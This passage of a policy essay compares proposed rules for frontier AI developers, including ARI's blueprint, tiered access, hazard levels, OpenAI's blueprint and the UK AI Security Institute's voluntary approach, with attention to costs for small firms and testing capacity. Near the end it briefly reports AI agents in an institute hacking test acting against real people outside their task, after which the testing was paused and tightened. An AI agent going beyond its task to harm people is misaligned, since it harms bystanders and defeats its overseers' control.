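Senators had earlier discussed a less rigid approach. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The plan would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

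Courts have often refused to interpret "reasonable" more leniently for beginners. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though the person hurt was her instructor, who knew she was a beginner. If American courts took the same view of AI developers, the forty-person firm's inexperience would not reduce its obligations.

Approval can cover access to a model as well as its release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it works in, and its purpose and safety record. Its highest rating on any of these would determine its tier, so many low ratings couldn't hide one very high one, as they could in the bank regulators' tool. A developer couldn't lower the tier by calling a powerful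 system educational. The forty-person firm's system would belong in the top tier, so only vetted organizations could use it and nobody could publish its weights.

Within a tier, a system with proven safeguards would get the widest access allowed, and one without such proof would get the narrowest access or move up a tier until its developer supplied the evidence. A less mature developer would therefore face tighter limits than a mature one with an equally capable system, the reverse of maturity-scaled duties.

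### Testers and examiners from outside

The most detailed plan for outside checks is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Under the plan, some government staff would test AI companies' models, and others would examine how the companies work, the way Federal Reserve supervisors watch the largest banks.

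ARI makes a persuasive case for both tests and examinations, since a regulator with only one could miss a failure that the other would have caught. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing about it, and an examination can reveal that the company never ran the tests.

The examiners would also check separately whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough to meet federal standards. The state-required audit in Illinois would also check the first. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass the first check and fail the second. ARI would let accredited private firms help with the first, but the government would always decide the second.

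Under ARI's stop rules, each company's framework must state when the company will halt development or deployment. If the company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the work stops until they resolve the dispute. Senior officials could also order an immediate halt for dangers not anticipated in the standards. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

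This would be a strong regime for the companies it covers, but it covers only developers that have trained, or started training, a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Of the four developers compared earlier, it would cover the market leader, the retail group with its mediocre shopping assistant, and the well-funded startup, provided the startup spent the money for its training compute (about $278 million at the assumed prices) within a year. The startup is a less mature developer that Anthropic's framework would exempt. ARI's thresholds would not cover the forty-person firm. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability and wants the regulator to adopt a capability-based definition once a workable one exists.

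*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each. It bases the levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

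Under a common scale, the forty-person firm and a market leader would need the same protection for equally dangerous models, and companies couldn't choose their own thresholds. But the document has no method for finding dangerous models outside the leading companies, and it gives the examiners no express power to stop a release. Its penalties are clearest for military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the harm that followed.

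Britain has chosen a voluntary route for now. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with companies and other governments on good practices, some of which could later become formal standards. The institute says that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. It says it aims to contribute expertise rather than impose requirements, so a small firm could ignore the practices.

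The AI Security Institute has published a testing playbook for anyone from a single researcher to an organization starting from nothing, with links to free code. A firm could adopt parts of it without taking on the whole system. This kind of help makes a duty easier for a small developer to meet without lowering the standard, though the firm would still need the judgment to know whether it has tested hard enough.

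The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want more than voluntary practice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), their report, lists things missing from British regulation, including a legal right of access to models, independent verification, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Those safeguards would matter most if the firm planned to publish its weights.

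### The proposals side by side

The table includes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law because it handles the decision to stop very differently from the other proposals. The blueprint would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause.

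| Proposal | Trigger | Check on the organization | Stop rule | Help for small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Any one score over a limit, or special chemical or biological training | Outside review of assessments; yearly audit | Halt until the required safeguards are in place | Cheap tests and light duties below the limits |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's variant | One model above a compute or training-cost threshold | Company-wide duties, content left open | Left open | A high threshold |
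| Hadfield's register | A model beyond a set frontier | Disclosure to the government | Suspension of registration | Little paperwork, no required tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI | New federal regulator, without binding safety standards | Government may block a dangerous model | Government evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New federal regulator | No release without approval | Government evaluations |
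| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Government may block a model or limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluations |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside leading companies | No express power to halt | None |
| ARI's blueprint | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private firms | Halt conditions in each framework; emergency orders | Exemption below either threshold |
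| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | Yearly independent audit of large developers | None; evaluators only recommend | Narrow scope |
| AI Security Institute's plan | None, since it is voluntary | None required | None | Free guidance and code |

Government evaluations help a small developer only if the government pays for them. Rules with a narrow scope or a high threshold help by exempting the developer, which is safe only if the developer's system is harmless.

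### What it costs and who pays

Businesses that object to the cost of AI rules often mean the cost of many overlapping ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responds to principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants federal testing to play a part in AI safety. He argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law helps only if it replaces the states' laws. By contrast, more than a dozen advocacy groups, including ARI (2026), wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask Congress for binding standards and compulsory independent evaluation, and urged it not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

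ARI's blueprint offers a partial compromise. A company that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy any state duty that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. It would not have to prove the same thing twice, but it would still have to do more wherever a state required more. That seems fair, though it would not satisfy anyone who wants a single national rulebook.

Replacing duplicate paperwork with a single federal form might save the forty-person firm a lawyer's fee, but it would not cover the larger cost of protecting a dangerous system, such as guarded computers. METR's template spares most small firms that larger cost by starting with cheap tests. Only firms whose systems may be able to do severe harm then face the full cost.

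### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Whether these requirements keep newcomers out depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither. If a government charged every developer the same fee, it would favor the leaders. If it paid for the tests with general taxes, or charged developers in proportion to revenue, a startup would still have to pass the tests but could afford to take them.

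Established companies could also gain by shaping the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would develop its methods with frontier developers, using measurements they supply. Khan warns that a neutral law would then amount to an industry regime, because whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that officials need the companies' expertise, but recommends that officials publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision themselves.

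ARI's rising standards carry a similar risk. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next round. A rich company could adopt an expensive measure that added little safety, and its rivals could then be legally required to do the same. To guard against this, ARI requires the regulator to use its own judgment, and the regulator need not follow the industry's best practice. The regulator could go further and assess how much each new measure reduces the hazard, which would rule out measures that add expense without improving safety.

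These risks of favoring incumbents are real, but the present arrangement also favors them. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A large company with lobbyists in Washington can probably find out what officials want, but a small company would be better off with published criteria.

### Whether governments can do the work

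Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories and thinks government staff could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. ARI lists five areas of risk, so five developers would mean 25 examinations per round. In the next phase of ARI's plan, a private firm would also examine every developer in every area alongside the government, for a total of 50 examinations.

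If cheaper training brought another forty companies over the threshold, a round would require 225 government examinations. ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise to judge the hardest questions, but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously, so it proposes eventually bringing in private firms. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. No private firm could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer, and the examiners would rotate.

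Hiring may constrain CAISI, the US institute that tests AI models, more than money does. A draft House bill from June implied about $100 million a year for the institute. Khan points out that running tests is fairly cheap, but that the people who know how to design them can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Hiring from those companies is almost unavoidable, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs.

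Lack of legal authority is another limit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

Government testers also need mature processes. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and that it was able to resume most testing around October 1. Pausing was the right decision, but a law that depended on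 those tests would have had to specify what developers should do in the meantime.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers could release their models without penalty if the government missed its testing deadline for lack of staff or equipment. Suppose the testers can handle ten models a quarter and developers submit fifteen. Five would reach the public untested, and one of them might be the forty-person firm's. If the law made developers wait for testing, no model would be released untested, but the queue would grow by five every quarter and harmless products would be delayed too.

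Khan suggests a limited extension when the government is late. A quick first screen would help more, because it would probably show that most of the fifteen models are well below any dangerous level, and those could leave the queue within days. The testers could then spend their time on the few that failed, and the law could reasonably require those to wait.
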